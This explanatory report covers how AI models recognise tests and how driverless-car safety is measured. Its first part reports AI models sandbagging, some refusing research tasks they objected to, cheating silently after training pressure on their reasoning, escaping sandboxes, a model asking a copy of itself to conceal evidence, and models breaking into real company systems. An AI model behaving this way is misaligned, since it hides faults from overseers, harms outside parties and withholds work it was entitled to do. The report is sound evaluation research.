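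Without being asked, an early version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7% of cases when it didn't write out its reasoning and 17.1% when it did. The figures for Sonnet 4.5 were higher, at 26.5% and 36.3%. Yet Opus was slightly better at telling tests from real work, by two or three percentage points in some settings, so ranking the two models' ability to recognise tests by how often they mentioned one would have put them in the wrong order. GPT-5 never mentioned a test, but the researchers couldn't see its reasoning.

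Souly and colleagues found no sabotage. An AI grader flagged some cases, but in every case that people reviewed, the model had given a reasonable justification for a weaker approach. Two of the Claude models also often submitted a job without attempting it because they objected to the research. Sandbagging is hard to establish because a poor result can also come from an honest judgement or an open refusal. Testers need evidence that the model could have done better and hid this. Training the model on demonstrations, as Clymer and colleagues recommend, can show that it could have done better, but not why it didn't.

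Researchers still disagree about whether larger models are better at recognising tests. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) examined 15 open models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that recognition increased regularly with size. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) tested that claim on 11 models from three families, using probes, which are small classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a text comes from a test. In two of the families, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the best probe did not improve steadily with model size and sometimes did worse on larger models. The strength of the internal signal also didn't match the models' outward behaviour.

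The earlier study left out Qwen models because their results looked anomalous. Excluding such results makes a regular trend easier to find, so the later study is the better guide to small open models. Neither study can establish what happens in models as large as the leading ones.

### What companies report about their newest models

Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share one underlying model, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict, and Denar's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that the company expects the problem to grow. Test awareness is also much higher in Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on the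 company's safety report, though the evidence on how much it affects results is mixed.

OpenAI measures a broader category it calls metagaming, which is any reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored. It used GPT-5.4 Thinking to flag such passages in the reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol. They were slightly more common than in GPT-5.5, and especially common in coding tasks that were impossible to complete. They almost disappeared when OpenAI had the model continue real conversations. On some tests they also became rarer during training, but OpenAI warns that the model may still have such thoughts and only have stopped writing them legibly.

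Metagaming doesn't always spoil a test. If the test measures whether a model obeys an instruction to write in capitals, thinking about hidden unit tests makes little difference. In a programming test, the same thoughts could change the result.

These rates aren't comparable between companies, because they depend on the tests as well as the model. In Anthropic's own tests, Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time, at most half the rate AISI found.

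### Better behaviour, and worse

Researchers can try to suppress recognition to find out whether it affects behaviour. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* describes how Anthropic did this in 2025. The company's researchers found patterns of activity inside the model that represented ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". These patterns had grown stronger during training and were active when the model read invented emails that gave it a chance to blackmail someone. When the researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so recognition explained only part of its improvement.

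Google DeepMind researchers collected 400 runs of Gemini models on tasks in which a goal conflicts with an ethical rule, 60 on a number-guessing game that the model could win by cheating, and 100 on a blackmail scenario. In one task, a clinic needs complete patient records before an audit, and the model can either admit that data is missing or make it up. An AI judge read Gemini's full reasoning for signs that the model considered the situation contrived.

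Gemini misbehaved almost as often when it clearly thought the situation was artificial as it did overall. But it misbehaved less when it suspected a trap or a safety test, and more when it thought the situation was a puzzle or a piece of fiction it should play along with.

This makes both failures and passes harder to interpret. In the earlier example, a harmful model that doesn't recognise the test fails it 70% of the time and a sound model fails it 1% of the time, so a failure raises the probability that a model is harmful from 10% to 89%. If half of the sound models fail because they take the test for a game, a failure raises that probability only to 13%. Testers therefore can't assume that a test result is either a minimum or a maximum for misbehaviour in real use.

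Google DeepMind points out that these results are correlations. Experiments that change the clues give better evidence of cause. In *Testing Gemini Models for Scheming Tendencies*, removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the instructions reduced sabotage. The model that Qi and colleagues trained on hackable tasks refused to help with a terrorist plot in an ordinary conversation. But according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, it could be made to help by telling it that it would be graded and letting it see the grader.

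A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* describes how a miscommunication left 141,006 runs of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests with full internet access. In three of those runs, Claude models broke into real companies' systems, which they at first thought were part of the exercise. One model stopped when it realised its mistake, but the attacks continued in the other two runs.

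### When fewer faults could be bad news

METR found the cheating that had spoiled its measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring, because the model's misconduct was fairly open. OpenAI had also caught and disclosed further incidents, including attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. A company that notices such incidents would probably also notice more serious misconduct, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. METR said it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection.

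Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of its runs and the company's monitors catch 90% of those cases, so the company sees misconduct in 9% of runs. With the next model, it sees misconduct in only 1%. The company can't tell from this count whether the new model misbehaves in about 1.1% of runs and gets caught as often as before, or still misbehaves in 10% and gets caught only one time in ten.

Carried too far, this reasoning would count both faults and their absence against a model. METR avoids this by naming evidence that could distinguish between the two explanations, such as whether the developer trained the model against its own written reasoning, and how well the company monitors its staff's use of the model. An outsider who can only question the finished model can't check either, which is why METR wants much deeper access to companies' internal systems. Without such evidence, a fall in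 visible faults is still good news on balance, since developers do try to train faults away, but it is weaker evidence of improvement than its size suggests.

Visible faults have since become rarer in some models. Gray Swan found a low cheating rate for GPT-6.2 Astra, and faults fell steeply across versions of Mythos in Anthropic's own tests. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weak sandbox, a restricted environment that the model had to escape to solve most of the tasks. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

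Mythos 5.2 also voices the most suspicion, so it may simply have recognised an artificial sandbox more often. But Claude Opus 5.5 did almost as well, at 3.3%, while voicing suspicion less often, which counts against this explanation. Opus 5.5 may still have recognised the tests without mentioning it.

### Training that taught silence

Google has shown that training can hide a fault without removing it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the company's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which examines a small training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning and was not part of any released model. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of cheating shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

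If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number rose by 26%, as the signs of shortcuts in its solutions did, then the number it took silently would have risen from 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned in its reasoning would have fallen from 89 to 80. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have recorded a small improvement, and a count of suspicious words would have shown a large one.

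In a similar run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure caused the model to stop mentioning it. The experiment was about shortcuts, not recognition of tests, but testers look for signs of both in the model's reasoning. Similar pressure on remarks about tests could plausibly have the same effect. According to thezvi, Google avoids training directly against its monitors for this reason.

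Models may also be getting better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. OpenAI gives models instructions about their reasoning, such as to avoid certain words, and records how often they comply. In passages of around 5,000 tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol complied only 1.3% of the time, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5.5. But Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, has more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark did not yet exist.

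### Is it only a habit of speech?

A sceptic could accept these rates but doubt that they matter, because "this might be a test" could be a stock phrase that models produce whenever a situation looks odd. Their training data includes a great deal about AI tests, and much of their training consists of graded tasks. Some evidence fits this view. Souly and colleagues saw models mention a possible test, carry on with the task and later reason confidently as if everything were real. OpenAI also found metagaming during training, when nobody was trying to assess the model's safety.

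Damping the internal patterns behind Sonnet 4.5's remarks about being tested changed what the model did in some cases, which suggests the remarks weren't only a habit. The experiment isn't conclusive, because the damping may also have weakened the model's notion of "suspicious content", which might make it easier to fool in general, including in real use. A cleaner experiment would delete only the remark and let the model continue from there.

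Anthropic suspects that a model that recognises a test is not trying to deceive anyone, and that the recognition merely makes its ethical principles more salient. Even so, the result would overstate how well the model behaves outside tests, just as a restaurant kitchen may be cleaner on inspection day without the cook intending to deceive the inspector. The sceptic is right that a single remark proves very little about a model's motives, but whatever the motive, testers need to know whether recognition changes behaviour if they want to predict it.

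### Realistic tests, real conversations and internal signals

Testers can make recognition harder by making tests more realistic. AISI built its simulation on Petri, an open-source testing tool, and copied the real Claude Code's tools and pattern of requests. When Sonnet 4.5 compared transcripts from the two, it rated AISI's version less test-like 74% of the time. The simulation can also go back and try another approach when the model's output expresses suspicion. This produces transcripts with fewer such remarks, but Souly and colleagues acknowledge that the method may partly select for suspicion that the simulator fails to detect.

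Tests for alarming behaviour are the hardest to make realistic, and they are also where realism matters most. Google DeepMind finds it very difficult to get a model to do anything alarming without some drama in the scenario, and that drama is a clue that the scenario is a test. The company's best examples start from odd behaviour that people have reported in real use.

Another approach is to start from real use. OpenAI does this by having a new model continue old conversations. To check the method, OpenAI applied it to GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's actual behaviour. The results were typically off by a factor of 1.2 for banned content and 1.5 for other misbehaviour. For coding work, another model simulated the tools' responses. When GPT-5.6 Sol was given a real record and a simulated one and had to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 42% of the time, fairly close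 to the 50% expected from guessing.

Of the remedies for test recognition, testing a model on old conversations seems the most useful for finding common faults, but it can miss rare ones. If a model would do something disastrous in one conversation in a million, a sample of 100,000 has only about a 10% chance of including a case. Old conversations also contain only the opportunities that people gave earlier models. A newer model may get access to more valuable systems, and past records can't show what it would do with them.

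Reading a model's internal activity could in principle reveal that it recognises a test, even when its output never mentions it. In the study of 11 open models, the signal was clearest in the later layers of small models and the earlier layers of large ones, and its link to behaviour differed between model families. A probe that works on one model may therefore need fresh checks on the next. Outsiders also can't use these methods unless the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

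Researchers can suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. Google DeepMind argues that if a well-behaved model then starts to misbehave, the result is worth reporting, even though the intervention might have caused the misconduct. If a badly behaved model improves, that is only weak evidence that it is safe.

Even partly suppressing models' recognition of a test would make a pass stronger evidence that a model is sound. Suppose suppression cuts the pass rate of harmful models from 99% to 60% and doesn't affect sound models. A pass would then lower the chance that a model is harmful from 10% to about 6%. If the intervention also confused sound models, so that only 60% of them passed, the chance would stay at 10%.

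## Driving: proving that failures are rare

A driverless taxi carrying passengers through a city is being tested in real traffic, but the worst crashes are very rare. In the United States in 2013, there was about one road death for every 92 million miles of driving. A single car travelling day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 420 years to cover that distance, so its whole working life would provide almost no evidence of whether it was safer than a human driver or several times more dangerous.

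### The rule of three

Suppose a car makes n trips and has the same chance p of crashing on each, independently of the others. The chance that it completes them all without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it does so, testers who use the standard 95% confidence level reject every value of p that would have produced such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The highest value they can't reject solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

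Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trips without a crash, the true crash rate could be anywhere from zero to 1% per trip, according to the statistical rule of three.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND study, applied this reasoning to road deaths. It counted miles instead of trips and used the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, only that it was no deadlier than human drivers. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

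Real fleets will have some failures, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars must drive to show a given improvement. If H is the human rate and C is the car's true rate, the distance is

n = C × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (H − C))²

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. If the car's death rate is 20% below the human rate, the formula gives 11 billion miles. Without the 0.842, it gives 5 billion, but the study would miss the improvement half the time. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, detecting a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same 100 cars.

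Milder outcomes are more common, so they need far fewer miles:

| What the fleet has to show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, if it has no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that is close to the human one | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million | 51 million |
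| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion miles | 161 million | 65 million |

It takes about 275 million miles without a death to prove that a car is safer than human drivers, and ten times as many, or about 2.75 billion, to prove that it is ten times safer. A car with the human death rate has only a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death, while a car that is ten times safer has a 74% chance. So as cars get safer, their own death rates become harder to measure, but it becomes easier to show that they are safer than human drivers.

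The fleets have also grown. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google had 55 test cars, which had driven themselves about 1.3 million miles in six years. That project became Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Waymo has since reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, about ten times as much as RAND's imaginary fleet would drive. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, but 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

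### Waymo's record on city streets

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in the car, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages and differences.

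| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers, same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% |

The largest estimated reduction, in serious crashes, is also the least precise because it rests on only three crashes. If the figure of 58 for human drivers is right, the 95% interval for the true reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. The same method gives a range of about 79% to 85% for all injury crashes. Neither range accounts for uncertainty in the human figures.

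Waymo gives no separate result for deaths because it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant one. Human drivers on comparable roads are involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or about six over Waymo's total distance. A fleet with two fatal crashes over that distance would look three times as safe, but average human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance.

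Waymo takes its own crashes for the comparison from the reports that American law requires of companies that run driverless cars. The human figures come from police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since dense districts have more crashes than quiet ones.

The two kinds of record don't cover the same crashes. Driverless car companies have had to report scrapes that no ordinary driver would mention, while people fail to report about a third of their injury crashes to the police. Waymo therefore raises the human injury crash rate to account for the missing reports. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for crashes that set off airbags or cause serious injuries, so if people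 under-report those crashes too, its figures understate the reductions.

Waymo's methods come from a series of peer-reviewed papers, many by its own staff. One found 80% fewer injury crashes over the first 7.1 million driverless miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and found no significant increase in any of 11 crash types.

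Waymo's advantage over human drivers still varies by type of crash. By June 2026, its cars had been in 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had. The advantage was much smaller in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with 169. A car can avoid running a red light, but it has less control over whether the driver behind is paying attention.

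Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers in general. The reduction was 90% compared with drivers of recent cars, which have better safety equipment. But the study wasn't fully independent, because Waymo collaborated on it with the insurer Swiss Re.

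The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read accounts of 736 crashes involving driverless cars from several companies. They judged that a reasonable person would or might have reported only 22% of them to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Its rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

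Waymo had no fatal crash in those 50 million miles, but this is very weak evidence about its rate of fatal crashes. Average human drivers would have about a one-in-three chance of driving that far without one. By the rule of three, Waymo's rate could still have been nearly three times the human rate.

### Which human drivers?

The size of Waymo's advantage depends on which human drivers it is compared with, and reasonable choices can give very different numbers. In Phoenix, Waymo's human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles. Without the correction for unreported crashes, it falls to 1.33, the figure Teoh and colleagues used in their IIHS study. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark without that correction is about 4.6, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study. The main reason for this gap is probably that Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gives more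 weight to the busy streets where its cars spend most of their time.

Waymo's choice seems fairer for judging how well its cars drive, because it compares them with people who face similar streets. But it makes the result depend on a statistical model of how risk varies within the city. Waymo finds 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, while the IIHS figures imply about 76% fewer, and both are large improvements.

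Another objection is that the average driver is a low standard. Human crash rates include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful, sober drivers had half the average crash rate, Waymo's 82% reduction would shrink to 64% when measured against them. Nobody can calculate the real figure from public data, because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo compares its cars with an unimpaired, attentive driver in other research, but not in its crash statistics.

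Professional drivers might also be a better comparison for a taxi service. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared driverless cars in San Francisco with people who drove for Uber and similar services. Waymo's cars crashed less often per mile than the human drivers. Those of Cruise, a rival that has since closed its driverless programme, crashed significantly more often. This evidence was early and covered only about a million Waymo miles, but it shows that one company's safety record can't establish that another company's cars are safe.

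Empty cars also make the injury figures look better, because a crash is less likely to hurt someone when fewer people are involved. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in their sample had nobody inside. But empty cars can't explain most of the difference. Airbags open whether or not a car has passengers, and crashes in which they open are also down by 82%.

These objections cast much more doubt on the size of the reduction than on whether there was one. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, concluded that the cars were safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". That limit matters because the calculation assumes that future miles will resemble those already driven.

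### Why the miles may not add up

The rule of three assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but Waymo keeps changing its software. Its crash statistics pool all the versions because splitting them would leave too few crashes to compare. If a company drives 4 million miles a week and releases a major update every eight weeks, each version drives 32 million miles. Even if a version caused no deaths over that distance, the rule of three could rule out only death rates above about nine times the human rate.

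Discarding all the miles driven by older versions would be too strict, since a new version usually shares most of its code with the old one. It is fairer to ask how much the driving adds to what engineers already had reason to believe. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a safety researcher's post on a mailing list for safety engineers, argues for this approach because nobody would put a car on the road without strong evidence from other sources.

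For example, suppose earlier tests leave engineers 90% sure that a self-driving car is ten times safer than human drivers, with a 10% chance that it is twice as deadly. After 50 million miles without a death, Bayes' rule lowers the chance that the car is deadlier from 10% to about 4%. The same miles prove very little under the rule of three. The Bayesian answer is more useful, but its accuracy depends on the initial 90% estimate.

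Miles driven in one place may also be weak evidence of safety in another. Waymo's comparison covers no freeways, and the cities in it get hardly any snow. Crashes on faster roads involve more energy, so a mistake that dents a bumper on a city street might kill someone on a freeway.

The hardest problem is that cars running the same software can fail together. When one person misreads a row of traffic cones, most other drivers will still read it correctly, but a fault in Waymo's software is present in the whole fleet. During a power cut in San Francisco, for example, robotaxis stopped working (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

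Suppose a city has a major power cut once every two years on average. A fleet might drive 200 million miles there in its first year without one. Those miles would not test how the fleet handles power cuts, even though they would look like overwhelming evidence of safety. The first power cut might then cause a thousand cars to fail on the same evening.

### Eleven closed lanes

Waymo's freeway service shows that cars with a good crash average can still have a serious fault. The company began driverless freeway rides in California in November 2025. It paused them in May 2026 after cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. A recall of driverless cars usually means a software change.

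The problem came back between 1 October and 6 November, when eight cars entered closed freeway lanes, according to the recall filing cited in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*. On 6 November, Waymo tightened the limits on where its cars could go, but three more entered a construction area marked with cones on 9 November. In a separate incident, a car tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic.

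On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides everywhere.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the company filed two recalls on 19 November, each covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. One was for the closed lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix when it announced that recall.

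The other recall concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. In May, a Waymo car stopped for an officer at an intersection. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and once they had cleared, the car drove on without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the officer's signal but didn't reliably keep obeying it while the officer was out of sight. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this problem on 6 November.

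The crash statistics could not have revealed the closed-lane problem, because they exclude freeways and count collisions, and none of the 11 entries caused a collision or an injury. Even if the statistics had covered freeways, they would have missed the fault until it caused a collision or an injury. In WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, Billy Riggs, a professor at the University of San Francisco, said the data still show that driverless cars are safer than people. That is a fair reading for city streets, but a low crash rate in downtown Phoenix doesn't show that the cars are safe around construction workers on a freeway.

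Near misses let the regulator act before anybody was hurt. They are also more common than crashes, so testers can learn from them sooner. There were 11 entries in 40 days. By the rule of three, Waymo would need roughly 109 days without an entry, at the same amount of freeway driving, to show with 95% confidence that a fix had cut the rate of entries by at least 90%. The real figure would be higher, because cars that make the same mistake in the same place are not independent trials.

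Repairs need that kind of check. In December 2025, Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars because some had driven past stopped school buses. Federal investigators are now examining whether the software update fixed the problem, since most of the violations came after Waymo said it had installed the update, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

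### Making rare dangers common

*Curse of Rarity for Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) named the underlying problem. Almost every mile of driving is uneventful, so even an enormous driving record contains very little information about dangerous moments. This makes it difficult to train and test a car for those moments, and each improvement to the car makes informative failures rarer.

Kalra and Paddock had already concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and called for faster methods. One is to create dangerous situations much more often than they occur on the road, then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Each test result gets a weight:

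weight = true probability of the situation / probability of the situation in the test

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously close on one trip in 100,000, and the driverless car crashes in 1% of those cases. If those are its only crashes, it crashes once every 10 million trips on average. Testers would need to simulate about 500 million ordinary trips to see 50 crashes.

Instead, they run 10,000 simulated trips and make another car cut in on half of them. The driverless car meets 5,000 cut-ins and crashes about 50 times. Each crash gets a weight of 0.00001/0.5, or 0.00002, so the 50 crashes count as 0.001 of a crash. Dividing by 10,000 trips gives the correct rate of one crash in 10 million trips. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate, the same as for 500 million ordinary trips, so the method is 50,000 times as fast.

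Real traffic is harder because danger can build up over many small moves by several vehicles. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to make dangerous moves when those moves would reveal most about the car being tested. They discarded the uneventful parts of the training data, so the algorithm learned only from critical moments. They drove a real automated car on test tracks among simulated vehicles and reported that their method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary testing.

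A developer can also test its car on crashes that have already happened. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its own car in place of one of the drivers. The car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had initiated the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These tests are demanding, but they can't establish a crash rate by themselves because they include only situations in which people failed. A driverless car might get into trouble where people rarely do, such as behind a row of traffic cones.

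Importance sampling does produce a rate, but only if the testers know how often each situation really occurs. If cars in the earlier example cut in dangerously on one trip in 20,000 instead of one in 100,000, the true crash rate is five times the estimate. Running more simulations would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it, because the error is in the weights. The estimate also depends on how well the simulated drivers imitate real ones.

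Developers can measure those frequencies for common hazards, such as drivers cutting in, without waiting for crashes, because ordinary traffic contains plenty of examples. The figures still vary between cities and over time, and a car that leaves large gaps invites more people to cut in.

It is much harder to know how often an officer at an intersection disappears behind passing traffic. If nobody thinks of that situation, its probability in the test may be zero, and no weighting can correct for the omission. A surprise that does occur in the test can also distort the estimate. Each of the 5,000 trips without a cut-in has a weight of about 2, so a single unexplained crash among them would raise the estimated crash rate about 2,000-fold.

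Developers can partly check the simulations by using them to predict how often a fleet will have minor collisions, which are common enough to count within weeks. If the prediction is badly wrong, the frequencies used for each situation or the simulated drivers need work before anyone trusts the estimate for deaths. A good match is encouraging, but it mostly tests common situations, while the estimate for deaths may depend on a few rare ones whose frequencies nobody has measured.

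## Driving in recordings and simulators

Simulations can test a car on rare dangers often, but only if the simulated street responds to the car as a real one would. Replaying a recording is not enough, because a driving policy, the learned function that turns a car's sensor readings into actions, affects what happens next. Unlike an answer on a written exam, each action can change the rest of the test. If the policy steers left, the car's cameras see a different view a moment later, and the driver in the next lane may brake.

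### Half a degree to the left

Open-loop testing compares a policy's plans with a recording. Closed-loop testing carries out the plans and lets them change what happens next.

Suppose a policy always aims half a degree too far to the left. In an open-loop test, it receives the camera images from thousands of moments in a human driver's trip and plans a three-second path from each one. At 10 metres per second, the planned positions are off by 9, 17 and 26 centimetres after one, two and three seconds, an average of 17 centimetres. That would be an excellent score, but the errors don't build up from one test moment to the next because each begins with the human driver back in the middle of the lane.

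In a closed-loop test, the car keeps drifting because nothing moves it back to the centre of its lane. A car 1.9 metres wide that starts in the centre of a 3.5-metre lane has 80 centimetres to spare on each side, and this one reaches the edge in about nine seconds.

A good policy would correct the drift, but one trained to imitate people may not have learned how, because people seldom let their cars drift that far. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that this weakness persists even when developers collect more recordings.

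Open-loop tests can also give good driving a low score. If the human driver passed a parked van immediately but the policy waits for a cyclist first, its plan is safe but many metres from the recorded path. The tests remain popular because they use real images, give the same result every time and run quickly, while a closed-loop test in a simulator can take hours for each model.

### Driving without looking

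For several years, researchers compared driving policies on nuScenes, a set of recorded trips designed to test how well software recognises objects. They usually scored a policy by its L2 error, the average distance between the positions it planned and those the human driver actually took.

*Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes* (2023), by Baidu researchers, showed that a driving policy can do well on this score without camera images. The paper describes a small network that received only the car's past path, speed and similar readings. Its L2 error was about 20% lower than that of policies that used camera images.

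The past path came from a human driver, so it may have made the driver's next moves too easy to predict. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed it in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, leaving only the car's speed, acceleration and turning, plus a command such as "left". The blind network still had an average error of 35 centimetres, compared with 37 for VAD and 46 for UniAD, two leading policies that use cameras. Its collision rate was about the same as theirs.

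The main reason was that 73.9% of the data showed cars driving straight ahead, where continuing at the same speed is usually right. The scores also didn't penalize paths for crossing the edge of the road, which the blind network's paths did nearly twice as often as UniAD's. Even the policies with cameras made little use of the images. When Li and colleagues gave VAD blank images, its planning score hardly changed, but when they gave it a false speed, it produced wildly impractical paths.

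Later comparisons confirmed that a low L2 error is a poor predictor of closed-loop driving performance. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found no significant correlation between the two among seven policies, though seven are too few to rule one out. Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. They tested 83 planners and found almost no relation between displacement error and closed-loop results.

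### The tests that replaced it

*NAVSIM* (2024) introduced a compromise. The policy sees real images and plans four seconds of driving. A program then carries out the plan on a simplified overhead map, while the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements. The score for each scene is

score = N × D × (5P + 5T + 2C) / 12

N is 1 if the car causes no collision, 0.5 if it hits a stationary object and 0 if it hits a road user. D is 1 if the car stays on the road and 0 if it doesn't. P is the car's progress as a share of what a reference planner could safely achieve, T is 1 if the car never comes too close to a collision, and C is 1 if the ride is comfortable. A safe, comfortable plan with 80% of the possible progress scores 11/12, or 0.92, but it would score zero if it took the car off the road.

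NAVSIM's designers also removed the scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. This cut the score for doing only that from 79% to 22%, while human drivers scored 95%. But *Driving on Registers* (2026) already reports a policy that scored 94.6%, almost matching the human drivers.

Cao and colleagues designed the second version to test whether a policy can recover from its own errors. It first scores the plan the policy makes from the real images. It then scores a new plan for each of several images from positions up to two metres to either side of the human driver's path. The positions closest to where the first plan ended count most, and the final score is the product of the scores from the two stages. To score well, the policy that aims half a degree to the left would now have to steer back.

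The second version also checks traffic lights and the direction of travel, and waives a penalty if the human driver broke the same rule in that scene. For example, a policy can cross into the opposite lane to pass an obstacle if the human did. This allows sensible rule-breaking, but only in scenes that a human has already driven.

In Cao and colleagues' comparison, the new score accounted for 80% of the variation in closed-loop results, compared with 70% for the single-stage approach. Those closed-loop results came from another simulator, not from driving on real roads.

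Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop. It runs policies on 220 short routes, each with one dangerous situation, in CARLA, a simulator with hand-built towns. The score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for every offence: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes the route but hits another car and runs a red light scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 42. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) cautions that the policies have usually seen the test towns in training.

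Wang and colleagues compared eight policies on NAVSIM and Bench2Drive and found a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would mean the same order on both. The clearest exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to Bench2Drive's penalties for slow driving, but that explanation is doubtful because the scoring protocol they used for this comparison reports slow driving separately.

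A fourth approach uses human judgments of good driving. *WOD-E2E* (2025), from Waymo, contains 4,021 recorded segments of situations that make up less than 0.03% of everyday driving. People rated possible paths through them, and a policy scores well if its plan is close to a path they rated highly. Raters can reward caution or courtesy that no formula describes. But they judge each path on its own, so this is still an open-loop test that can't show whether the car would recover from a mistake.

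### What the reward leaves out

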